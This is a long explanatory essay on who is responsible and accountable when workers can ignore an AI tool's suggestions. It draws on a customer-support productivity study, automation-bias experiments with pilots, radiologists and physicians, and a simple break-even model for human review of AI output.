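# AI assistants whose suggestions workers may ignore: who is responsible and accountable

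## How the arrangement works, and what responsibility means in it

An AI suggestion tool proposes an answer or a decision to a worker but does not carry it out. A support agent sees a draft reply to a customer, a doctor sees a recommendation about a patient, and a programmer sees a few lines of code. Each may use, edit or ignore the suggestion, and the worker usually remains responsible for the result. The vendor builds or sells the tool, and the employer puts it into use and directs the staff. EU law calls them the provider and the deployer.

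In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied an early, large-scale example from customer support, a chat assistant that a Fortune 500 software company introduced among its agents in 2020 and 2021. They write that the agents "remain responsible for the conversation and are free to ignore or edit" the tool's suggestions. Because they were studying productivity, they did not ask how this freedom relates to the agents' responsibility, but they describe the work in enough detail to pose the question properly.

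### One chat, step by step

The customer, usually the owner of a small American business, describes a technical problem in a chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of someone who cannot track an employee's hours during business trips. The tool processes the whole conversation so far, because the right answer depends on it. If the customer mentioned earlier that she has the premium version of the software, she should already have mobile timekeeping and the agent needs to find out what has gone wrong, whereas with the standard version she needs to upgrade.

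Suggestions then appear only on the agent's screen. Some are wording for the next message, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap"; others are links to the company's internal technical documents. The agent can paste the wording in, change it or write something else, and the customer sees only what the agent sends. The tool processes the updated conversation after each customer reply, and an average chat lasts about 40 minutes. The tool often offers nothing, because it has too little training data for the situation. Even when the system was running normally, 30 to 40% of chats had no recommendations.

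The vendor built the tool on a model from OpenAI's GPT family. It trained the model further on past support conversations, labelled by how each one ended, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. It also trained the model to favour replies that expressed empathy or pointed to the right document. A suggestion to a new recruit is therefore roughly a guess at what one of the best agents would have written.

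The software company employed some of the agents, and four outsourcing firms employed the others. Of the agents in the study, 89% worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The software company set the budget for the tool, and managers in each office chose who would get it and when. A customer with a complaint about bad advice might therefore have dealt with someone employed by an outsourcing firm, who was working on behalf of the software company and using a tool from a third company.

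Language models sometimes produce false or irrelevant text, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that giving the agent the final decision makes such text less likely to reach a customer. The company therefore relied on its agents to filter the tool's suggestions. It prepared them for this with one three-hour online session, led by an employee of the vendor. Agents received no further training in the tool because the vendor's small product team could not keep supporting thousands of users.

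### What happens if the worker does nothing

A suggestion takes effect only if the worker acts on it. This distinguishes suggestion tools from two other ways of using AI. Under full automation, the software acts without human involvement, as when a chatbot answers customers by itself. Under supervision, the software also acts by itself, but a person watches and can step in. If the supervisor is distracted, the software's output still takes effect.

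Lawyers and engineers often describe the difference by a person's position relative to a loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They distinguish this from a human on the loop, who oversees the process, and from processes with no human involvement or oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the same distinction and describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. The support agent is in the loop because no AI text reaches a customer until the agent sends it.

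Crootof and colleagues adopt their definition because most regulators think in those terms, but they call it problematic because people affect algorithmic systems in many ways besides being present at the point of decision. With the support tool, for example, the vendor's engineers, the top performers whose chats went into the training data and the managers who scheduled the rollout all shaped the message that a customer read, though none of them was "in the loop".

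Engineers have drawn finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. A recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (The "agents" in that title are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.) The approver's role is similar to the support agent's in that the software stops at certain points and waits for a yes. But a support agent has been in the conversation from the start, while the software contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems still to solve at the approver level.

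The meaning of "override" varies with the level of autonomy on these scales. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), the lowest level belongs to a tool like a grammar checker, which changes nothing until the user approves. A human "override" appears at the fourth level, where a system runs continuously and a person can overrule it. For a suggestion tool, an override is the worker's decision to reject or change what the AI suggested. This takes effort, because the worker has to write a reply when an acceptable one is already on the screen.

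The reason for having a person there at all also varies. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, and being someone who can answer for the outcome. The stated benefit of giving the support agent the last word is error correction. An employer can easily assume that whoever was there to catch a mistake must also answer for missing it. But correcting errors requires skill, time and information, whereas an employer can assign the duty to answer for the outcome to anybody.

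### How often the agents followed the tool

The tool reached the agents in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because training places and licences were scarce. In an average team 5% of active agents had it in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. This staggering gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues their comparison. They had 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 appear in the data with the tool switched on, and they estimated the equation

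y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ_t accounts for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and α_i accounts for lasting differences between agents. X_it is the agent's months of experience, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. AI_it equals 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how much an agent's output changed after they got the tool, compared with colleagues who did not yet have it.

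The estimated gain was 0.30 more problems resolved per hour, or 15% above the earlier average of 1.97. Most of it came from speed, as chats became 8.5% shorter and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed on average. Managers chose who received the tool first, so the comparison was not a randomised experiment. Other statistical methods put the gain between 0.22 and 0.58 problems an hour, and a small randomised pilot, with 22 agents in the treated group, points to 0.20. Some sources cite 5,179 agents and a gain of 14%, figures from the abstract that Brynjolfsson and colleagues posted in April 2023. Their 2025 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* gives 5,172 agents and 15%.

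The effect varied widely with agents' skill. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

The adherence rate, the share of the AI's suggestions that a worker follows, averaged 38% in this study. The vendor counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something highly similar. In the middle half of agent-months (one agent's record for one month), the rate was between 23% and 50%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that ignoring this many suggestions may be appropriate, since some are wrong or irrelevant, and they cite a similar range of adherence, 27% to 46%, for programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

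Adherence rose over time. Agents with more than a year in the job began at 30% and those with less than three months at 37%, and within five months the groups had converged at a higher level. Highly skilled agents increased their adherence as fast as anyone else, although the tool made them only slightly faster and slightly lowered the quality of their work. The economists suggest that sceptical agents may have come to see the value of the suggestions, or that agents may have been relying on the tool too much, accepting adequate replies because they were available. The first explanation fits another of their results, that agents who followed the tool most closely in their first month gained close to 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed it least. The second fits the top agents better, since the replies they wrote themselves had been of slightly higher quality. Automation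 bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, could also produce this pattern, as could bonuses that reward speed.

An adherence rate does not show whether agents exercised judgement. An agent who follows 38% of suggestions may have picked out the good ones, or may have been too busy to look at the others. The study did not sort suggestions into right and wrong, and it measured quality by resolution rates and customer ratings, so it does not show how many customers acted on bad advice. The figures show that refusal was common in this workplace, but not how often agents refused when it mattered.

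### Four meanings of "responsible"

In an invented example, a customer asks how to correct a payroll tax filing, the tool suggests an instruction that was right two years ago, the agent sends it, and the customer pays a penalty. Such a question would be ordinary, since payroll, taxes and account access made up half of the chats in the study. Whether the agent is responsible for the penalty depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

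A person can be responsible for something in the sense that it is their task. For example, the agent's task is to give customers correct answers, and the vendor's is to test the model. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for judging whether such an assignment is reasonable. The duty should be clear and suit the context, the person should be able to perform it with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. A duty to check every suggestion could fail the last two criteria if the agent has had three hours' training and has a target for chats per hour. *What's my role?* (2024) mentions that an assignment can also go wrong when nobody has the duty, when two parties have it at once, or when nobody has told the person who has it. In the tax case, the vendor might count on agents to catch outdated advice while the agents assume that the vendor has removed it.

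Causing the outcome is a separate matter. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. The set here includes the stale suggestion, the agent's decision to send it and the customer's reliance on it. Had any one of these been missing, the others would not have led to the penalty. The agent, who pressed send, is therefore one cause among several. The vendor, whose training data contained the old rule, and the employer, who put the tool on the agent's screen, are also causes. By design, the test does not rank causes by importance.

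Responsibility can also mean deserving blame, which Porter and colleagues call moral accountability. The person must have caused the outcome, but causing it is far from enough.

The remaining sense is legal liability, which in the tax case would mean owing the customer compensation. *What's my role?* also counts court orders and punishment as forms of liability. Porter and colleagues treat causation and a legal duty as necessary for liability, but neither as sufficient. A party can owe compensation without deserving blame. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

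Software can be responsible in only two of these senses, by having a task and by causing an outcome. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and that it cannot owe compensation, because no legal system treats it as a person. Companies can both deserve blame and owe compensation. Saying "the AI got it wrong" therefore only identifies a cause, and anyone who wants to assign blame or obtain compensation has to look to the people and organisations involved.

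Members of the public seem to draw some of these distinctions without being taught them, though not always in the same way. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes an experiment on AI-assisted bail decisions in which participants assigned tasks, authority and obligation much more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causation, blame and liability about equally to both. They assigned little liability to either, possibly because they thought the court or the government should pay. Bail decisions are very different from customer support, and one experiment is limited evidence, but it suggests that people will not infer from a worker's job description that the worker alone is to blame.

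The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, adds a fifth meaning of responsibility, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. It also gives priority to the question of whom somebody is responsible to, which leads to accountability.

### Being called to account

The standard analysis of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a manager, a court, a professional association or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such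 as damage to a reputation. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

By this definition, the support agents were accountable to their managers. Each agent had a weekly individual meeting, managers reviewed a selection of conversations, and pay depended partly on results. The agents were less accountable to customers, who could give a poor rating or ask for a supervisor. (Requests for a supervisor fell by almost a quarter after the tool arrived.) The vendor was not accountable to customers, who did not see the suggestions and so could not know there was a vendor to question. For this reason, Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability, though not sufficient. In the tax case, the vendor's records could show whether the agent had copied the instruction or made it up, and a manager who passed judgement without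 checking them would miss part of what happened.

Accountability is different from blame and from liability. An agent may have to explain a message to a manager but deserve no blame because the explanation is entirely good. The employer may compensate the customer without anyone asking the agent for an explanation. These ideas are easy to confuse because English speakers use "responsible" and "accountable" interchangeably. Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" to mark the difference.

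### Control, knowledge and the right to ignore advice

Porter and colleagues, following a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and met two further conditions. The control condition requires that the person could in practice have chosen not to cause the outcome, which excludes someone who acted under duress. The knowledge condition requires that the person did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people can generally expect from one another.

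The right to ignore a suggestion gives an agent some control over her answer, because she can type a different one. The adherence figures suggest that this choice was real in this company. But control is a matter of degree, and an agent with several chats open can refuse any single suggestion more easily than she can scrutinise all of them.

The right to ignore a suggestion does not give workers the knowledge to judge it, so it is of little use to someone who cannot tell that the suggestion is wrong. In the study, the tool shortened chats by about 10% on the topics that an agent met most often and by about 15% on those the agent met least. The newest recruits gained the most. Suggestions helped most when agents knew least about the problem, and those agents were also the least likely to notice a mistake.

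The tool linked to technical documents, so an agent with a few minutes to spare could check its suggestions. Agents also seem to have learned from it. During system failures, when no suggestions appeared, those who had followed them closely still finished chats faster than before they had the tool. But the estimates for those periods are noisy, and speed is weak evidence that agents could spot errors.

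There is a serious case that workers who may ignore advice should answer for using it. Only the agent saw both the customer's problem and the proposed reply before the message went out, and someone who expects to answer for a message has a reason to read it first. But the vendor decided what the tool would suggest, and the employer decided how much training the agent would have and how many chats to expect in an hour. If the agent alone answers for the effects of those decisions, the agent becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Whether it is right to hold the worker responsible depends largely on how people treat advice from a machine and how much room their workplace leaves them to refuse it. The answer may also differ from one sense of responsibility to another. A manager can fairly ask an agent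 to explain a message even when the agent deserves no blame and owes no money for it.

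## Why people accept wrong suggestions

Workers who may ignore a suggestion still have to notice when it is wrong. In the 1990s, as automated aids spread through aircraft cockpits, psychologists began to study how well people notice such errors. They called the tendency to rely too much on these aids "automation bias".

The bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something that the system did not flag. A support agent who sends a customer an outdated tax instruction from the tool makes an error of commission. If the agent also overlooks the customer's second problem because the tool's draft did not cover it, that is an error of omission. The right to ignore suggestions helps only against errors of commission, because in an error of omission there is no suggestion to ignore.

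### How people stop looking

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight computer-simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about another six.

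Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%, so they knew it could be wrong but still often failed to look at the gauges.

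Students still did better overall with the aid. Skitka's averages imply that they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, about two fewer on the events it missed, and about four fewer on those it got wrong. Relying on it was reasonable, as it is for many workers who have a good suggestion tool. But the resulting errors occur in exactly the cases where the person was supposed to catch the tool's mistakes.

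People seem to overlook evidence partly because a suggestion often arrives before they have looked at the case. Someone who already has a plausible answer has less reason to search for another. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe the suggestion as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning a shortcut people use instead of looking carefully for information.

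Checking also takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked values extracted by an AI against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and either accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction required extra work, and those with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer.

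A run of correct suggestions lowers attention further. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A vendor that improves its tool will reduce the number of wrong suggestions, but workers may then accept a larger share of those that remain.

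Sharing a task with software may also weaken a person's sense that the task is theirs. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.66 for errors of commission and 0.44 for errors of omission. But these figures come from only 39 students, who answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had already done.

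People also sometimes accept a wrong suggestion after looking at the evidence against it. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of automation bias in hiring, cites earlier work in which some users looked up information that contradicted the system and still followed its advice. They gave the advice more weight than the facts, even though a log of their clicks would show that they had checked.

### Radiologists and physicians

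Students in a simulator have little at stake and no expertise to rely on. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly from an AI system. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

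| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's grade was right | Correct when the AI's grade was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the study compared this with their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, and correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that helps to separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. Wrong advice reduced the professionals' accuracy below baseline, so it did more harm than just depriving them of correct advice.

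*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to hospitals, because the AI system was simulated. The rate of wrong suggestions was also very high, at 30%. It is hard to say which way these conditions distort the result. If errors are rarer in practice, radiologists might catch a smaller share of them, because they would have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. But radiologists also have more reason to be careful with a real patient.

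Errors of omission occur in radiology too. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. In these cases, median sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists detected, fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they missed many of them because they did not examine the right area, rather than because they misjudged what they saw.

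The experiments from the 1990s and the mammography study used systems that announced an event or assigned a grade, whereas language models write out a line of reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how physicians respond to such reasoning, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

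Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, so the effect in those cases was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

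This trial resembles many workplaces because nobody had to use the AI. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the tool prevented the harm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of 72 physicians using the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors. Physicians who also saw a rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so such help was still useful with a newer model.

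Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on an online work platform for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks that resembled their jobs, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. One likely reason is that paid online participants want to finish quickly and have no incentive to review the advice.

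*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations in which some of the doctors had help from a chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the comparison does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, which is when automation bias matters. The Pakistani physicians were also experts doing something close to their normal work, and wrong advice still made their performance much worse. Expertise and real stakes probably reduce the bias, but it would be rash for an employer to assume they remove it.

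### Fluent text and explanations

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them and on how well the available interventions work. Language models may make errors harder to detect because their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers. When a person writes about an unfamiliar subject, hesitation and muddled wording often give the reader some warning, but a worker reading a model's draft may get none.

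Fluent wording could plausibly strengthen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly. The trials with ChatGPT did not vary the style of the recommendations, so they cannot show whether style matters. Some indirect support comes from recent research on office work with language models, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in which fluent help gave people a strong feeling of understanding while they learned the least. A worker in that position would feel confident approving a draft without having become any better at judging it.

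Explaining an AI's answers often makes workers more likely to accept them, whether the answers are right or wrong. Seeing the AI's reasons should help a worker spot bad ones, but an explanation of a wrong answer also gives the worker reasons to believe it. If those reasons sound plausible, the worker may take them as confirmation.

According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the results are mixed because explanations reduce the acceptance of wrong advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. In the tax example, a link to the current rule would let the agent compare it with the draft in seconds. Three paragraphs on why the instruction is correct would give the agent more to read and, if they rested on the old rule, nothing to check the instruction against. *Trusting the Tool* gives a similar condition, that verifying the answer must be easy compared with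 doing the task alone.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of information shown with an AI's suggestions. Users found detailed reasoning helpful, but it had little effect on how much they relied on the AI. Visual explanations produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. When users saw the AI's confidence, they followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Seeing its past performance seems to have led them to rely on it more even when it was wrong.

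The content and timing of an explanation also affect whether people accept wrong suggestions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Showing them every time helped less, probably because people stopped reading them closely.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* observes that most of this research used questions with a few fixed answers. A draft reply to a customer, however, can be mostly right but contain one wrong instruction, and workers can accept it in part. A support agent might rewrite the greeting but leave the wrong instruction in place.

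### Whether answering for the result makes people check

Employers who leave the final decision to workers assume that people who must answer for the result will check the AI's suggestions more carefully. The experimental evidence for this is more limited and more mixed than one might expect.

In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Accountability may work once a person feels it. It may also be that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case an employer's instructions would not reproduce the effect.

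*Check the box!* summarises a more encouraging result from a 2000 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. People who were made responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, verified the automation more and made significantly better decisions. The result does not show that making people responsible for speed makes them careful, and a worker whose manager counts finished cases has a reason to check less.

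The experiment in *Check the box!* itself comes closest to ordinary office work. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had put three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the software had not recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

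The researchers gave one group only basic instructions and told another that similar systems had made errors. They told a third group that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The third group reported feeling more responsible than the others, at 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 in the group with basic instructions, but they did not check the ratings more. The group that had heard about system errors did check more, and more checking was associated with better choices of applicants.

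The study was small and could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants also faced no penalty for choosing badly, so their accountability was weak by Bovens's definition, which requires possible consequences. Even so, the students accepted the responsibility and behaved much as before, which should worry an employer who relies on a policy stating that staff remain responsible for what they approve.

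A second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA supports the same conclusion. In it, 144 students flew the simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training learned that they could verify the aid's instructions. A second group learned that they must verify them, and a third learned how to avoid errors of commission (following wrong instructions) and omission (missing events the aid didn't announce). Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those who had to verify followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the other groups. Neither having a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference to either kind of error.

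In both experiments, telling people how the system or its users go wrong was more effective than telling them that checking was their duty. A duty to check may be too vague to act on, while people who know the typical errors know what to look for.

Research outside automation also suggests that the kind of accountability matters. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, those held accountable for their accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable for reasoning well. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while a support agent may never hear that a wrong answer led to a customer paying a penalty. Holding people accountable for accuracy does little if nobody finds out which answers were accurate.

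Researchers have not yet settled how accountability affects people who use current AI systems. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, varies people's trust in an AI forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors. So far, there is some evidence that people accept fewer wrong suggestions when they are held accountable for accuracy, but very little that they do so when an employer merely tells them they are responsible.

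### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. People seem to forgive a colleague's mistake more readily than a machine's, although *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) stresses that the effect depends heavily on context.

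Aghazadeh and colleagues also argue that accountability makes people pay more attention to an algorithm's flaws. A manager who must justify a figure to regulators would therefore think more about those flaws than one making an internal decision. If they are right, accountability could make workers refuse more suggestions without making them better at telling which ones to refuse.

Rejecting a correct suggestion can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

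Whether people accept too many suggestions or reject too many depends partly on how their trust in the system compares with their confidence in their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, traces this idea to experiments by Lee and Moray in 1992. People who trust the system more than themselves tend to follow it, which helps to explain why novices are so vulnerable. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a small simulation in which radiology residents at the higher level of training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias. The same person can also make both mistakes, accepting suggestions unchecked on unfamiliar topics and dismissing good ones on topics they think they know.

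Whether people accept a wrong suggestion also depends on the errors they have already seen, which can make them either more careful or more dismissive. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid, but *Check the box!* cites studies in which people who met system errors during training relied on the system less and checked it more afterwards. The response may depend largely on whether people have a practical way to check the next suggestion. Without one, people who lose trust can only refuse more suggestions or carry on as before.

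Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies in an experiment on identifying military targets. Each participant first made a judgement alone, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. Comparing the two answers shows how many people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which is cleaner evidence of automation bias than a high rate of following advice. The 236 cadets from West Point, the American military academy, were less prone to distorted judgement than 702 demographically similar members of the public from nine countries, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

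Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. They also treat the two tendencies as distinct, so reducing one need not increase the other. A well-trained person can reject bad advice and still accept good advice, so an employer does not have to choose between staff who trust the AI too much and staff who trust it too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree on whether time pressure makes it harder to tell good advice from bad, and the effect may depend on the task.

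## When a human's corrections reduce errors and when they add them

A worker who can reject a suggestion can fix the AI's mistakes, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether review improves results depends on which happens more often.

### The break-even point

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the chance that the worker turns a wrong suggestion into a right result, and f the chance that the worker turns a right suggestion into a wrong one. After review, some of the AI's mistakes remain because the worker did not correct them. They make up e(1 − c) of all cases. The worker has also spoiled some of the AI's right answers, which make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

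e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is e. If the worker fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share f of the right ones, review reduces errors only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f, meaning the worker fixes more answers than they spoil. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when e = f/(c + f).

Suppose a worker corrects half of the wrong suggestions (c = 50%) and spoils 3% of the right ones (f = 3%). The break-even point is then 3/53, or about 5.7%.

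| AI's error rate | Answers fixed per 10,000 | Answers spoiled per 10,000 | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 270 | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 283 | 283 | 5.7% |
| 2% | 100 | 294 | 3.94% |

The worker is equally good in every row, but a better tool leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. When the tool is wrong 2% of the time, this worker is useful only if they spoil no more than about one right answer in 98. At an error rate of 0.5%, the limit is about one in 400.

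c and f also change as a tool improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people check a tool less carefully when it is nearly always right. If this cut c from 50% to 25%, the break-even point would rise to 10.7%. But f may fall too, because workers who trust the tool disagree with it less. If a worker accepts every suggestion, c and f are both zero, the final error rate is e, and the employer is paying for a review that changes nothing.

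The formula counts all errors equally, although some do much more harm than others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimates from radiologists' decisions that they treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease. If all the tool's mistakes were missed diseases and all the worker's were false alarms, that weighting would lower the break-even point in the example from 5.7% to 2.9%, so review would still do slight harm at 2%.

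It is also easy to overestimate c by assuming that the worker and the tool make different mistakes. If a support agent learned an outdated tax rule from the same manual the tool was trained on, the agent will approve a suggestion that repeats the rule. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of humans and AI systems made more accurate diagnoses than either alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out. The best results came from several humans and several systems together, but most workplaces pair one worker with one tool.

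An average error rate also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Overrides can reduce or increase a system's fairness. Judges' overrides of risk scores can put Black defendants at a disadvantage, while caseworkers' overrides in child welfare may reduce racial disparities.

### Managers, judges and radiologists

Few employers can measure c and f directly, because they would need to know the right answer in every case. Economists have instead compared the results of people who override often or well with those of other people or the algorithm.

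*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. People hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer, which mattered because the median worker left after 99 days.

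Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. If managers had been making exceptions because they had information that the test missed, their hires should have done better. Top-rated ("green") applicants who were first passed over and then hired in a later month also stayed about 14% longer than the lowest-rated ("red") applicants chosen ahead of them. The managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity either, since there was no sign that exceptions raised output per hour.

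The study was not an experiment, and its data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green applicant declined. The managers also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

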